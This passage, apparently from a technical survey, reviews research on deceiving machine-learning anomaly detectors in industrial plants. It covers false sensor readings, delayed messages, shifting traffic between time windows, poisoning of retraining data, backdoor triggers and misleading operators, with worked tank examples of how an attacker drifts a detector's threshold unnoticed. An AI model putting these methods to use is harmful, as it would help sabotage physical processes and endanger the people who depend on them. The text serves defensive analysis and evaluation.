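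In the tank example from the first section, the attacker wants an overflow and controls only the level reading, which goes to both the PLC and the detector. While the valve is open, the detector forecasts a rise of 1 centimetre a minute. If the attacker reports that rise, the reading reaches 80 on time and the PLC closes the valve before the tank overflows. To keep the valve open longer, the attacker has to report a slower rise, which produces a residual.

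The result seems to contradict the other experiments, but the attackers faced different tasks:

| | Erba and colleagues | Zizzo and colleagues | Kravchik and Shabtai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the false readings go | Detector only | Detector only | PLC and detector |
| What causes the damage | A separate manipulation of the plant | A separate manipulation of the plant | The false reading itself |
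| What counts as success | Fewer attacked samples flagged | No alarm during the whole attack | No alarm, and the damage still happens |
| Result | Recall as low as 0.07 | 50 of 53 detected attacks hidden | Damage lost once the detector monitored a second signal |

Zizzo et al. and Kravchik and Shabtai both used SWaT, a white-box attacker and similar types of detector, so the difference in access is the most likely explanation. An attacker who causes the damage by other means can make the false readings ordinary enough to pass the detector.

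Despite Kravchik and Shabtai's result, an attacker with the limited access they assumed might still succeed. They mention an earlier study in which false sensor readings brought a reactor to a dangerous pressure while two other detectors, a linear regression and a simple neural network, scored the readings as normal. A patient attacker could also exploit the detector's tolerance for small errors. In the previous section, an error of 0.1 centimetres a minute was too small to stand out from the noise, but it made the tank overflow after 200 minutes. The attacks in the SWaT recording were not designed to be that slow. Kravchik and Shabtai note that they could test only the recorded attacks and had no plant on which to check the effects of the altered readings.

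They consider their attacker the more realistic one, because sensors are often scattered over a large area while the PLC sits in a guarded building. That is plausible for someone who tampers with a remote sensor, but in the best-documented incidents the attackers compromised the PLC itself. Stuxnet's code ran inside the PLC, and the attackers in the US campaign of 2026 changed PLC programs and falsified operator displays. Attackers with such access can damage the process through the PLC's commands while sending false readings to the detector, so they are closer to the attacker that Erba and colleagues assume.

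## Can an attacker hide in the timing of messages?

The attacks in the previous section replace true values with false ones, which have to agree with the rest of the plant's data. An attacker can avoid that problem by delaying messages without changing the values in them. The controller then acts on late information and moves valves at the wrong moment, and the detector receives data in which the timing of events is inconsistent.

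*Unleashing the Power of Unlabeled Data* (2024), a study of frequency control in power grids, defines the attack as a delay in delivering commands. The control centre issues a command y(t) in time slot t, the attacker holds it for τ slots, and the actuator receives it at time t + τ. *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (2021) also includes delayed sensor readings in its definition and notes that the attacks need few resources.

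The error that a single delay causes is roughly

error ≈ v × d

where v is the speed at which the process changes and d is the delay. The level in the first section's water tank changes by 1 centimetre a minute. If its reading arrives a minute late, the valve closes at 81 centimetres instead of 80 and opens at 39 instead of 40. The tank overflows only if the delay reaches twenty minutes.

A controller that corrects continuously can react much worse. Suppose a controller removes half of the level error every minute and has to lower the level by 10 centimetres. With prompt readings, the remaining error is 5 centimetres after one minute and 2.5 after two. If the readings are three minutes old, the error e follows

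e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.5 e(t−3)

and the controller goes on correcting an error that it has already removed. The level falls to 12.5 centimetres below the target, then climbs to 15 above it, and the swings keep growing.

A detector could notice the delay in the process data, where water starts to flow later than usual after a command, or in the network traffic, where the gaps between messages change. But as *Unleashing the Power of Unlabeled Data* points out, ordinary network latency also delays signals, so the detector has to tolerate some lateness. A detector that receives readings every 15 minutes, as in the simulated water system of Erba and colleagues, cannot detect a one-second delay.

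### Learned delays on a liquid-mixing testbed

Pasikhani and colleagues tested whether an attacker could learn delays that do damage without raising alarms. In their testbed, two storage tanks feed a mixing tank through a pump and valves, according to a recipe. One attack program sets when the interference starts and how long it lasts, and a second selects which messages to hold back. Both were trained by trial and error in a simulation before the researchers tried them on the real equipment. A slow strategy gives more weight to staying hidden, and an aggressive one to immediate damage. According to the appendix, the slow attacker can delay a signal by at most 0.15 seconds and the aggressive one by at most 0.4 seconds.

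The defenders were five neural networks of different designs. The paper's ranking of their inputs puts the arrival time of messages first, followed by the contents of the messages to and from the PLC. Against an attacker who delayed messages at random, the five networks had a recall of 0.84 to 0.99. Against the learned attackers, recall was lower:

| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Slow strategy | Aggressive strategy |
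|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.69–0.70 | 0.70 |
| Grey-box | 0.28–0.37 | 0.60, with one network at 0.29 |
| White-box | 0.001 or less | about 0.002 |

The recall of 0.29 is probably a misprint. The paper also reports that network's precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and these imply a recall of about 0.59.

### How far the recall figures can be trusted

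In the black-box tests precision was only about 0.51, so nearly half of the alarms were false. How bad that is depends on the share of the test data that was under attack:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of the data under attack, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate. If half of the data were under attack, the networks flagged about 70% of attacked samples and 68% of normal ones, which is little better than guessing. If a tenth were under attack, the false-alarm rate was about 8%, and the networks were still of some use.

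Pasikhani and colleagues don't state what share of the data was attacked. Their training method gives extra weight to attack samples, which suggests that attacks were the rarer class. But precision lies between 0.505 and 0.509 for all five networks and both strategies. When alarms are unrelated to attacks, precision equals the share of attacked data, so such uniform values look like random guessing on a roughly balanced test set.

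A more serious problem appears when one works out the false alarms from the published precision and recall. For one of the networks, DenseNet, these are the false alarms for every 1,000 attacked samples:

| Test | False alarms per 1,000 attacked samples |
|---|---|
| Random delays | about 190 |
| Slow, black-box | about 680 |
| Slow, grey-box | about 240 |
| Slow, white-box | about 0.2 |

False alarms come from normal data, so the attacker's knowledge should hardly have changed their number if the network, its threshold and the mix of data had stayed the same. But in the white-box test the network raised almost no alarms of any kind, and a detector that never raises an alarm has a recall of zero even against a clumsy attacker. Some of the fall in recall from 0.70 to 0.001 may therefore come from a change in the detector or the test data. The paper doesn't give enough detail to separate this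 from the effect of the attacker's skill.

The paper's other recall figures don't settle the matter. When the researchers compared their pair of programs with a single program that did both jobs, average recall was 6.3% for the pair and 41.7% for the single program. The 6.3% is far below the black-box result of about 70% and doesn't match the grey-box or white-box results either. In another comparison on the same testbed, recall for the slow attack was 18%. The paper doesn't specify what the attacker knew in either comparison.

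That further comparison also weakens the baseline. It includes four simple delay schemes without learning, which the detectors caught only 41% to 58% of the time. The random delays that the networks caught reliably came from what the paper calls an "extreme" attack, so they may have been easy to catch because they were severe. The detectors also had lower recall on all four simple schemes than on the learned black-box attacker in the main results, the opposite of what one would expect if learning made attacks harder to detect. Learning did help within the comparison itself, where the slow learned attack was harder to detect than any of the simple schemes and did more damage than three of them.

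The researchers also ran the attack in three simulated factories with conveyors and robots, where recall for the slow strategy was 0.28 to 0.30 for the black-box attacker and 0.12 to 0.14 for the white-box one. More knowledge again helped the attacker, but much less than on the mixing testbed. Pasikhani and colleagues published the study in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*. It supports the general finding that small delays can be hard to detect more strongly than it supports the exact recall figures, which need independent replication before anyone uses them to estimate risk.

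### Slow wear and poorer products

The damage figures don't depend on the detectors. Over 100 runs, the slow strategy made the process miss its set points by about 3%, and the aggressive one by about 9%. A delay of 0.15 seconds could plausibly cause a 3% error in a short dose. If a valve should stay open for five seconds but closes 0.15 seconds late, the dose is 3% too large.

Whether a 3% error matters depends on the product. A 5% tolerance would hide the attack completely, but with a 1% tolerance the product would fail in the quality laboratory, where staff measure it directly and don't rely on the delayed signals. Pasikhani and colleagues give drug manufacture as an example in which such errors could endanger patients, but they only mixed liquids on a testbed.

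The researchers measured wear by counting how often the actuators moved. The slow strategy increased movements by 7.9% and reduced output by 4.1%, while the aggressive one increased movements by 17.1% and reduced output by 9.8%. If wear is proportional to movements, a valve that would have lasted ten years lasts about 9.3 years under the slow attack and 8.5 under the aggressive one. Nobody ran a valve until it failed, and valves don't all wear in proportion to use. Still, the estimate suggests that the slow attack would cost a plant money over many years and would seldom cause a sudden breakdown. An attacker would have to keep access for all that time, and a 4% loss of output might attract attention sooner than the worn valve.

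### Retraining the detectors on the attack

Pasikhani and colleagues also retrained the five networks on the attacks, a method called adversarial training. After 100 rounds, recall against the slow grey-box attacker rose from 0.28–0.37 to 0.43–0.50. Against the white-box attackers, it rose from almost zero to 0.05–0.08, so the networks still missed more than 90% of attacked samples.

Retraining hardly changed recall against the black-box attackers, which was about 0.70 before and between 0.68 and 0.73 after. The paper reports that F1 scores against the aggressive black-box attacker improved by 9% to 14%, but most of that gain came from fewer false alarms, which raised precision from about 0.51 to about 0.61.

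In a separate test, a combination of three networks had an average recall of 0.33 across different attackers. Adjusting the alarm threshold to recent conditions and smoothing the input raised this to 0.39. Adversarial training raised it to 0.49 against an attacker with fixed behaviour and to 0.45 against one that kept learning. The best combination, which added a detector trained by trial and error, reached 0.52. The results don't include false-alarm rates for these defences, so an operator can't tell whether the extra detections would be worth the extra alarms.

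### Moving messages between time windows

Ennaji and colleagues study a different use of timing, which they call a phantom state attack. The attacker changes the timing of the attack's own network messages, rather than delaying valve commands, so that the detector groups those messages differently.

Network detectors often divide traffic into windows of fixed length and calculate a few statistics for each. Suppose a detector has learned that six messages in one window indicate an attack. An attacker whose six messages would arrive just before a window ends can delay the last three until the next window, without changing the content or order of the messages. Each window then contains three messages, and neither looks suspicious.

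The researchers split the traffic into two-second windows and computed five statistics for each: the number of messages, their total size, the time they span, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between them. They trained three classifiers, two built from decision trees and one small neural network, on labelled traffic from two recorded datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense. They then shifted the recorded messages by up to one second and counted how many of the attack windows a classifier had previously detected now passed as harmless.

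| Recorded traffic | Detected windows that escaped, across the three classifiers |
|---|---|
| ToN-IoT: flooding, scanning, password guessing | 0–1.4% |
| ToN-IoT: backdoor | 17–23% |
| ToN-IoT: ransomware | 6% for both tree classifiers, 41% for the neural network |
| DataSense: malware, web attacks | 6–28% |
| DataSense: reconnaissance | 6–61% |
| DataSense: password guessing | 27–65% |
| DataSense: denial of service from one source | 79–91% |
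| DataSense: denial of service from many sources | 85–96% |

The table omits one category, the interception of messages between two devices, because only about 16 traffic flows in each dataset were suitable for the test.

The attack works only if a flow spans several windows and has messages near their edges. The two highest success rates come from traffic that ties up connections with a few slow messages. In such sparse traffic, the attacker can move every message out of a window, leaving the classifier no record to score. Ennaji and colleagues count the missing record as a success, although the classifier could still flag the displaced messages in a neighbouring window. They say they also calculate a success rate without the emptied windows, but their results by category include only one rate. The true effect on sparse traffic could be much smaller than 96%.

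Larger timing shifts move more messages into another window but are easier to notice. When shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds, 8.7% of the targeted messages changed windows on average, compared with 78.4% at a limit of one second. For the backdoor traffic, the researchers added four checks for manipulated timing. At the 0.1-second limit, 84% of the attacked traffic passed all four, but only 34% did at one second, mainly because one check compared the arrival times with the expected ones. So the attacker who hid 17–23% of backdoor windows from the classifiers would have set off a timing check about two thirds of the time. The researchers show no such trade-off for the denial-of-service traffic, where the attack looked strongest.

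The attacker sends the detector no test messages, so the attack leaves fewer traces than a rival method that did. The rival hid more of the backdoor traffic, but it made 29,120 queries for that category, which a defender could have logged. An earlier timing attack, TANTRA, also used no queries and evaded three detectors at an average rate of 99.99%, according to Ennaji and colleagues. However, its attacker needed a recording of the target network's normal traffic to imitate, and the detectors were designed for office networks.

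The researchers describe two further tests but give no results for either. In one, the attacker guesses the time windows wrongly, and in the other, the attacker can delay messages but not send them early. The second missing result matters for applying the findings to delayed valve commands, because an attacker on the link between a PLC and a valve can't forward a command before the PLC has issued it. The experiments didn't include a controller or physical process, so they provide no evidence that shifted messages could damage a plant.

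### Which processes hide a delay?

Small delays are easiest to hide in batch processes such as blending, dosing and filtration, according to Pasikhani and colleagues. Tanks and buffers absorb brief interruptions, and successive batches already differ somewhat. Motion control and safety systems are much harder targets because a delay of a few milliseconds can be obvious or break a timing rule.

The difference comes from how far each process moves during the delay. In 0.15 seconds, the water tank's level changes by 0.0025 centimetres, too little for any sensor in the plant to detect, but a robot arm moving at one metre a second travels 15 centimetres. The robot could hit something, and its position sensor would show the error at once. The delay doesn't harm the tank, because the overshoot doesn't add up from one cycle to the next. The attacker does best with processes between these two, where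 each delay causes an error too small to stand out but the consequences accumulate, such as wear on a valve or a warehouse full of slightly wrong batches.

When the delay happens also matters, because a late command to close the valve affects a dose only if the delay comes at the end of the dose. Pasikhani and colleagues cite earlier research that used the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulator of a chemical plant, to study when an attacker should make a controller act on old data.

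Whether a detector exposes a delay also depends on what data it compares. The classifiers of Ennaji and colleagues used only network statistics, and the detectors of Pasikhani and colleagues relied heavily on them. Pasikhani and colleagues deliberately left out two kinds of detector that could expose a late command in ways the tested detectors could not. One kind checks physical invariants, such as a maximum time between a valve command and the start of flow. The other uses side channels, such as the magnetic field around a PLC. *Assessment of Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection and Classification for Industrial Control Systems* (2022) found that adding physical process data to network data improved detection of every type of attack it considered. The two timing studies therefore provide little evidence about detectors that compare each command with the plant's response.

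Such a comparison also needs a reliable clock. Ennaji and colleagues cite work in which false satellite signals corrupted the timestamps of power-grid sensors. In other work they cite, a device shifted a network's clocks by delaying synchronisation messages, and the synchronisation protocol could not detect the shift. If an attacker can shift a detector's clock, a late command can carry a timestamp that makes it appear on time.

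## Can an attacker corrupt what a detector learns as normal?

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the detector learns to accept attack behaviour as normal. Evasion and delays leave the trained detector unchanged. Poisoning could help most where evasion fails, as in Kravchik and Shabtai's 2019 experiments, where readings ordinary enough to pass the detector no longer caused damage. An attacker who has first changed what the detector accepts can send the damaging reading unaltered.

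### Why plants retrain, and who can reach the data

A detector trained only once goes out of date as the plant changes. Pumps wear and deliver less water, demand rises in summer, and a new recipe can change every set point in a day. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) describe two recordings made at different times on the same testbed. The signals had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one until researchers retrained it.

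When a detector is retrained, its training data can be corrupted in several ways. An attacker who controls a sensor can send false readings, which the historian stores with the rest. Staff can mistakenly label attack data as normal, for example by marking the wrong hours or merging two exports carelessly. An attacker with access to the historian can rewrite old records without interfering with the running process. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, note that faulty data processing can also distort stored values, even without an attack.

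### How small shifts move the boundary

Suppose a controller holds the level in a tank near 55 centimetres, and a very simple detector raises an alarm when the reported level is more than 5 centimetres from a learned average m. Each week the plant updates m with the week's mean reading x, provided there was no alarm:

m(new) = 0.9 m + 0.1 x

An attacker who can alter the readings sent to the detector and the historian wants the detector to accept a level of 75 centimetres. The limit is 60, so the attacker reports 60 all week, which raises the average to 55.5 and the limit to 60.5. Reporting 60.5 for the next week raises the limit to 61. If the attacker continues this way, the limit reaches 75 after 30 weeks, although no report was ever more than 5 centimetres from the current average.

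How long the attack takes depends on the plant's settings. If the new week counted for half of the average, the attacker would need 6 weeks. If the weighting stayed the same but the tolerance were 2 centimetres instead of 5, the attacker would need 90 weeks.

This attack has a flaw. After ten weeks the average is 60, and soon afterwards a true reading of 55 would itself raise an alarm, so the attacker can never stop falsifying. A neural network can learn more than one pattern, which gives the attacker a better option: teaching it an exception and leaving the rest of normal operation alone. Kravchik and colleagues look for poisoned samples P such that the detector, once trained on the true data and P together, meets three conditions (τ is again the alarm threshold):

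1. score(planned attack) ≤ τ
2. score(P) ≤ τ
3. score(normal data) ≤ τ

The condition on P is there because they assume that the plant retrains only on data that raised no alarm.

### Failure in 2020, success in 2021

The first paper in the series, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), reported a negative result. The attacker had full knowledge of the autoencoder used as the detector and of its retraining schedule, but controlled only one sensor, whose false readings went to both the PLC and the detector. The paper tried two ways of finding poisoned training data. Interpolation moves in steps from normal data towards the planned attack, shortening any step that would raise an alarm. Back-gradient optimisation calculates how a change to a training sample would alter the trained network's error on the planned attack.

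On artificial waves, both methods could hide moderate attacks, but they sometimes needed more poisoned data than there was original training data. On SWaT, neither method could hide any of the ten relevant attacks at full size. Many of these attacks were extreme. For example, one set a level sensor to 1.814 on a scale where the highest normal reading was 1.

When the researchers shrank the attacks, four of the ten succeeded, and the other six still failed at a magnitude of 0.25. Adding two related sensors to the model prevented the poisoning for three of the four. The fourth had needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, neither poisoning method could hide it. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated".

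A year later, with Biggio as co-author, they reported success on seven of the same ten attacks, all on water-level sensors. The table shows how many of the seven they could hide within 300 iterations and how many poisoned samples they needed. A sample is a stretch of data long enough to cover at least one full cycle of the signal. Sequence length is the number of consecutive readings the autoencoder reconstructs together.

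| Sequence length | Interpolation | Back-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 (1–11 samples) | 6 of 7 (1 sample) |
| 10 | 6 of 7 (1–31) | 5 of 7 (1–9) |
| 20 | 6 of 7 (4–35) | 5 of 7 (5–21) |
| 30 | 6 of 7 (5–39) | 4 of 7 (9–11) |

The 2021 paper does not discuss the earlier result, so any explanation has to come from comparing the set-ups, which differed most in their attacks. In 2020 the researchers used the recorded attacks, which contain the false readings but not the true ones behind them. In 2021 they imitated each attack by applying a similar change to a stretch of normal data, so they knew the true readings they were starting from. The change shifted the sensor's reading by at most the width of its normal range.

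The detector also changed. Normal data now ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, while the network could output values from −1 to 1, which left room for both drift and poisoned data. The detector monitored three or four signals, up from two in the main 2020 tests. Extra signals had protected the detector in 2020 but did not in 2021, so the milder attacks probably explain much of the difference in results.

The studies also reported success differently. The 2020 paper reports the largest version of each attack that the researchers could hide, while the 2021 paper reports whether they could hide the imitated attack at its set size within 300 iterations. Even an attack that succeeds within that limit could take a long time, because the detector has to accept each new sample after being retrained on the previous ones. At a plant that retrains once a week, 39 samples would take about nine months. In that time,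 natural changes in the process could undo the attacker's work, or an operator could notice the odd readings. Kravchik and colleagues describe this as a certain inherent robustness.

### Poisoning a process that reacts

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) repeated the SWaT tests and hid attacks in two other water datasets. They then moved to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, because recorded data cannot show how a plant responds to poisoning. They designed four attacks on it, each of which falsifies one flow sensor's readings and forces a safety shutdown.

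On the simulator, every poisoned reading disturbed the process. The controllers reacted and changed other signals, which could set off the detector. Poisoned readings could also shut the process down too early. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict how the process would respond and another to predict whether it would shut down. They gave up back-gradient optimisation here because its results were too erratic.

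| Attack | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The seven remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to help. This is the best evidence that poisoning can work on a running process when the attacker controls a single sensor. But the attacker had a perfect copy of the plant to practise on. The shutdown predictions alone used between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases per attack, and nobody could run that many trials on a real plant without being noticed.

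The attacker also knew how the detector worked. The 2022 study tested attackers who knew less, using artificial signals, with mixed results. Poison prepared for one training algorithm often worked on a detector trained with another. The text gives success rates of 40% and 28% for two alternative algorithms, but the published grid of results shows 13 and 9 successes out of 16, or 81% and 56%. Poison prepared for an autoencoder never hid an attack from a convolutional network in 70 settings, though it did lower that network's error. In the evasion experiments of Erba and colleagues, however, false readings prepared with an autoencoder usually got past a convolutional network. Keeping the detector's design secret may therefore protect better against poisoning than against evasion.

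### Attack samples in the training archive

An attacker who can write to the archive does not need to proceed gradually. Ozbek and colleagues tested what happens when attack data end up among the records of normal operation. They trained eleven detectors on SWaT data with 44 signals and contaminated the training set in three ways:

- They added attack samples chosen at random.
- They added the attack samples closest to the average normal state.
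- They added random noise to some of the normal samples.

The number of added or altered samples was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. The table gives each detector's F1 score and miss rate (the share of attacked samples it fails to flag) after clean training. It also gives the largest fall in F1 across the twelve combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Clean miss rate | Largest fall in F1 |
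|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 readings in a row | 0.881 | 0.203 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the data are around a sample | 0.876 | 0.137 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Spread of the angles to nearby samples | 0.874 | 0.201 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 0.867 | 0.203 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training sample | 0.848 | 0.226 | 0.648 |
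| One-class SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.292 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Distance from the main directions of the data | 0.813 | 0.308 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | How rare each signal's value is | 0.771 | 0.343 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance to large clusters | 0.754 | 0.387 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits isolate a sample | 0.733 | 0.416 | 0.000 |
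| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a robust centre | 0.726 | 0.321 | 0.126 |

Detectors that rely on local density, distance or angles were affected most. With only 1% random attack samples, F1 fell from 0.876 to about 0.40 for the local outlier factor, from 0.848 to 0.34 for nearest neighbours and from 0.874 to 0.31 for the angle-based detector. Each of the three missed roughly 70% or more of attacked samples in at least one test. The LSTM autoencoder, which performed best on clean data, fell to 0.44 at the same 1%. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually, to 0.57 at 10%.

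A little contamination is enough to mislead the nearest-neighbour detector because it scores a sample by its distance to the fifth-nearest training sample. Five similar attack samples in the archive can therefore make the next one look ordinary. PCA and the isolation forest summarise the whole dataset, so a few thousand odd samples carry little weight. Contamination did not make the isolation forest perform worse, but it missed 42% of attacked samples even without contamination. PCA's F1 never fell below about 0.77, the highest minimum of the eleven detectors.

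Choosing attack samples close to the average normal state did less harm than choosing them at random in small amounts, but it badly degraded the three local detectors at 10%. Noise made little difference at any amount. However, the noise was small, random and confined to the normal range, so we can infer little from this result about an attacker who pushes one sensor steadily in one direction, as in the tank example.

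The test was harsh on ten of the eleven detectors because the researchers split the SWaT recording at random, so the injected samples and the test samples could come from the same attack, seconds apart. These detectors had already trained on pieces of the attacks they were supposed to catch. An attacker who knows the planned attack would want to inject such samples, but an unrelated incident left in the training data by accident would probably do less damage.

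Ozbek and colleagues made the test easier for the detectors by setting each threshold on clean data that included labelled attacks, which most plants lack. A plant that sets the threshold from its contaminated records may miss many more attacks. If 1% of its training samples are attacks and they have the highest scores, a threshold at the 99.5th percentile falls in the middle of the attack scores, and roughly half of similar attacks would go undetected regardless of the detector's design.

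They also did not try an optimised attack. They cite earlier work outside industrial control in which poisoning distorted PCA detectors, so the stability of PCA here does not show that it can resist a skilled attacker.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that has no effect until the attacker adds a chosen pattern, called a trigger, to the live data. Testing the detector on attacks that lack the trigger will therefore not reveal the backdoor.

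There is little evidence from industrial data. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) trained a fault detector on a simulated power distribution grid and built a trigger generator into the training process. They report that the detector classified faults carrying the trigger as normal operation once at least 10% of the training samples were poisoned, and did so more reliably at higher shares. On data without the trigger, the detector's F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.84, a drop that plant operators could easily attribute to ordinary variation.

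Their attacker takes part in training, or at least receives feedback from it, and can later alter the live signals. A malicious supplier of detectors might have that much access, but someone who has broken into a single PLC would not. *TimeGuard* (2026), which studies backdoors in forecasting models in general, similarly objects that one published attack assumes control of every input variable, although the variables usually come from separate sources.

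### Detectors trained across several plants

Federated learning lets several plants train one detector without sharing their records. Each plant trains the model on its own data and sends only the model changes to a central server, which combines them. The shared detector learns from more situations, but one compromised plant can influence the detector that all the others use, and the server cannot inspect the data behind a change.

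The usual defence is to discard or down-weight changes that differ from the majority. But plants differ from one another for legitimate reasons, so a poisoned change may not stand out. Privacy measures make the problem worse, because encryption that hides each site's contribution from the server also hides the evidence needed to reject a bad one. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a system for oilfield networks, addresses this conflict.

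*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the training data directly. Each site must prove that its data obey physical rules, such as the one linking a tank's level to its inflow and outflow, before its contribution counts. A cryptographic proof lets the site do this without revealing its readings. In the main tests, three of ten sites were malicious and trained the shared detector on attack data presented as normal. Four of seven ordinary methods for combining contributions let through 73% to 100% of the fabricated data that broke the physical rules. On SWaT and a simulated water network, the physical check rejected all fabrications that broke the relations between signals. It rejected none of 25 honest datasets.

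Genuine recordings of past attacks are harder to exclude, because some of them satisfy all the rules. With nine rules, the check caught 20 of 35 SWaT attacks and prevented 78% of the loss in recall that such recordings caused (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). The check also fails if a site submits honest data for the proof and trains on something else. The "sites" were different periods from the same plant, which makes it easier to find rules that all honest participants satisfy than it would be across plants with different equipment.

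### Safeguards for retraining

The most obvious safeguard is to leave data that raised an alarm out of training. This forces the attacker to go slowly, but every successful attack by Kravchik and colleagues got past it. A related result suggests that anomaly scores are a weak filter in general. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes a way to alter the data engineers use to design a controller so that the controller performs worse but the anomaly scores stay the same.

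Kravchik and colleagues tested changes to the detector. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 increased the amount of poison required and made some attacks impossible. On SWaT, they could lower it to 0.05 without false alarms. Longer sequences also helped, although average F1 on the SWaT attacks fell slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with sequences of 40.

They also ran two autoencoders side by side, with sequence lengths of 2 and 22, and raised an alarm if either detected an anomaly. For the larger of two attacks on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to defeat the short-sequence detector alone, 5 to defeat the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 to defeat both together. That is a large gain from a simple measure, but the result comes from a single pair of detectors, and the attack still succeeded.

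The plant retrains to follow real changes, but a lower threshold excludes more of the data that show those changes. These tests don't measure that effect. The physical check of Nijsse and colleagues avoids this conflict because mass is still conserved when a pump wears. A single plant could apply the same check to its own archive before retraining, though it works only where the plant has the necessary meters. Ozbek and colleagues also call for integrity controls on training data but did not test any.

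Operators could also keep a frozen copy of the plant's first detector, trained on trusted records. In the tank example, the frozen copy would raise an alarm in the second week, when the reported level passes 60 centimetres, while the retrained detector would raise none in all 30 weeks. Neither Kravchik and colleagues nor Ozbek and colleagues tried this. Real wear would eventually set off the frozen copy too, and someone would then have to measure the tank by hand to learn whether the plant or only its data had changed.

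## Can operators and their AI tools be misled too?

After a detector raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether to believe it, find the cause and act. An attacker can interfere with each step. Staff may also rely on models that estimate unmeasured quantities, identify faulty components, forecast when repairs will be needed or explain alarms in words, and false inputs can make any of these models give wrong answers.

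### How false information leads to a wrong action

Operators rarely see the process itself. Their display shows current values, trend lines show how those values have changed, and alarms flag values outside their limits. From these and from experience, operators predict what should happen next, much as a forecasting detector does. Unlike the detector, they can also call a colleague or check the equipment in person.

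False information can lead the operator of the first section's tank into three kinds of mistake. If the attacker holds the inlet valve open and reports a gently falling level, the operator does nothing and the tank overflows. Stuxnet's looped readings created this kind of false calm. If the attacker reports 95 centimetres when the true level is 60, the operator may close the valve while the pump keeps running, and an hour later the tank is empty. If the attacker reports a constant level of 60 centimetres while water flows in at 40 litres a minute, the operator may suspect a leak and open a second inlet to compensate, so the tank overflows sooner.

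False alarms can do harm even when nobody acts on them. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that alarm errors from AI increase operators' mental workload, distract them and can lead to further mistakes. According to *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025), when a detector can't explain its alarm, the operator must choose between ignoring a potentially critical warning and carrying out a costly emergency shutdown on trust. An attacker who can trigger alarms at will could benefit from either choice.

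### Experiments with operators

Few controlled studies have tested operators with falsified displays. Lee and Seong (2019) observed that research on nuclear cybersecurity had focused on technology and had not yet considered that an attack might lead operators to take wrong actions.

The closest studies are small. In a pilot on a nuclear control room simulator, two licensed operators with 60 years of combined experience worked through ten scenarios over three days, some of which showed false information on the displays. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* describes a training session, also with two operators. After five minutes of normal work, the trainers began sending erroneous data from a power company's stations. Once the operators noticed, they had to contact the company and find the source. The researchers tracked the operators' heart rate and eye movements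 to study their workload.

Groups of two are too small to show how often operators would be deceived. Even if only 22% of all operators would notice a false display, two operators chosen at random would both notice it about 5% of the time.

IFE (2020), a Norwegian research institute, reports a case in which a reactor operator knew how the reactor normally behaves and so recognised that something was wrong, but did not suspect a cyberattack. Existing safety procedures were enough to bring the plant to a safe state. When told of a possible attack, the operator began to doubt some of the other information too. This doubt helps if that information is also false, but if it is true, the operator loses information that could help control the plant.

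Larger studies have examined how alarms should present information, not whether an attacker can exploit them. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 volunteers into four groups of 23 in a simulated control room. One group had unfiltered alarms, and others had filtered alarms or an AI decision-support system. In *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant microworld simulation*, undergraduates trusted three-state alarms more than two-state ones and performed better with them.

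*Safety vs. Security* (2019), a larger study from aviation, simulated attacks on three cockpit systems with 30 pilots. Depending on the system, 27 to 30 of them said they would respond the same way in a real aircraft. Simulators may therefore be a reasonable way to study such attacks, although the pilots were only predicting their own behaviour. Twenty-eight thought simulator training for cyberattacks would be valuable, but some warned that it must not teach pilots to ignore or distrust their systems. Similar training could also teach plant operators to ignore or distrust theirs.

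### Which sensor caused the alarm?

When an alarm covers the whole plant, staff still have to work out where to look. Attribution methods rank the signals by how much each contributed to the alarm. The simplest method ranks them by residual size. In the first section's autoencoder example, the valve and inflow readings both had residuals of 0.40, so the ranking cannot show which one is wrong.

Other methods calculate how the total error would change if a signal changed, either by trying altered inputs or by using gradients. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, compared eight attribution methods and five detectors. They used 156 manipulations of individual signals: 43 from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 that they simulated on the Tennessee Eastman process. Earlier, Kravchik and Shabtai had found the manipulated signal among the few largest residuals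 in eight of ten SWaT attacks. The larger test gave much worse results for the same simple ranking:

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Manipulated signal ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear forecast, each signal separately | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| Pattern over time, each signal separately | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% |
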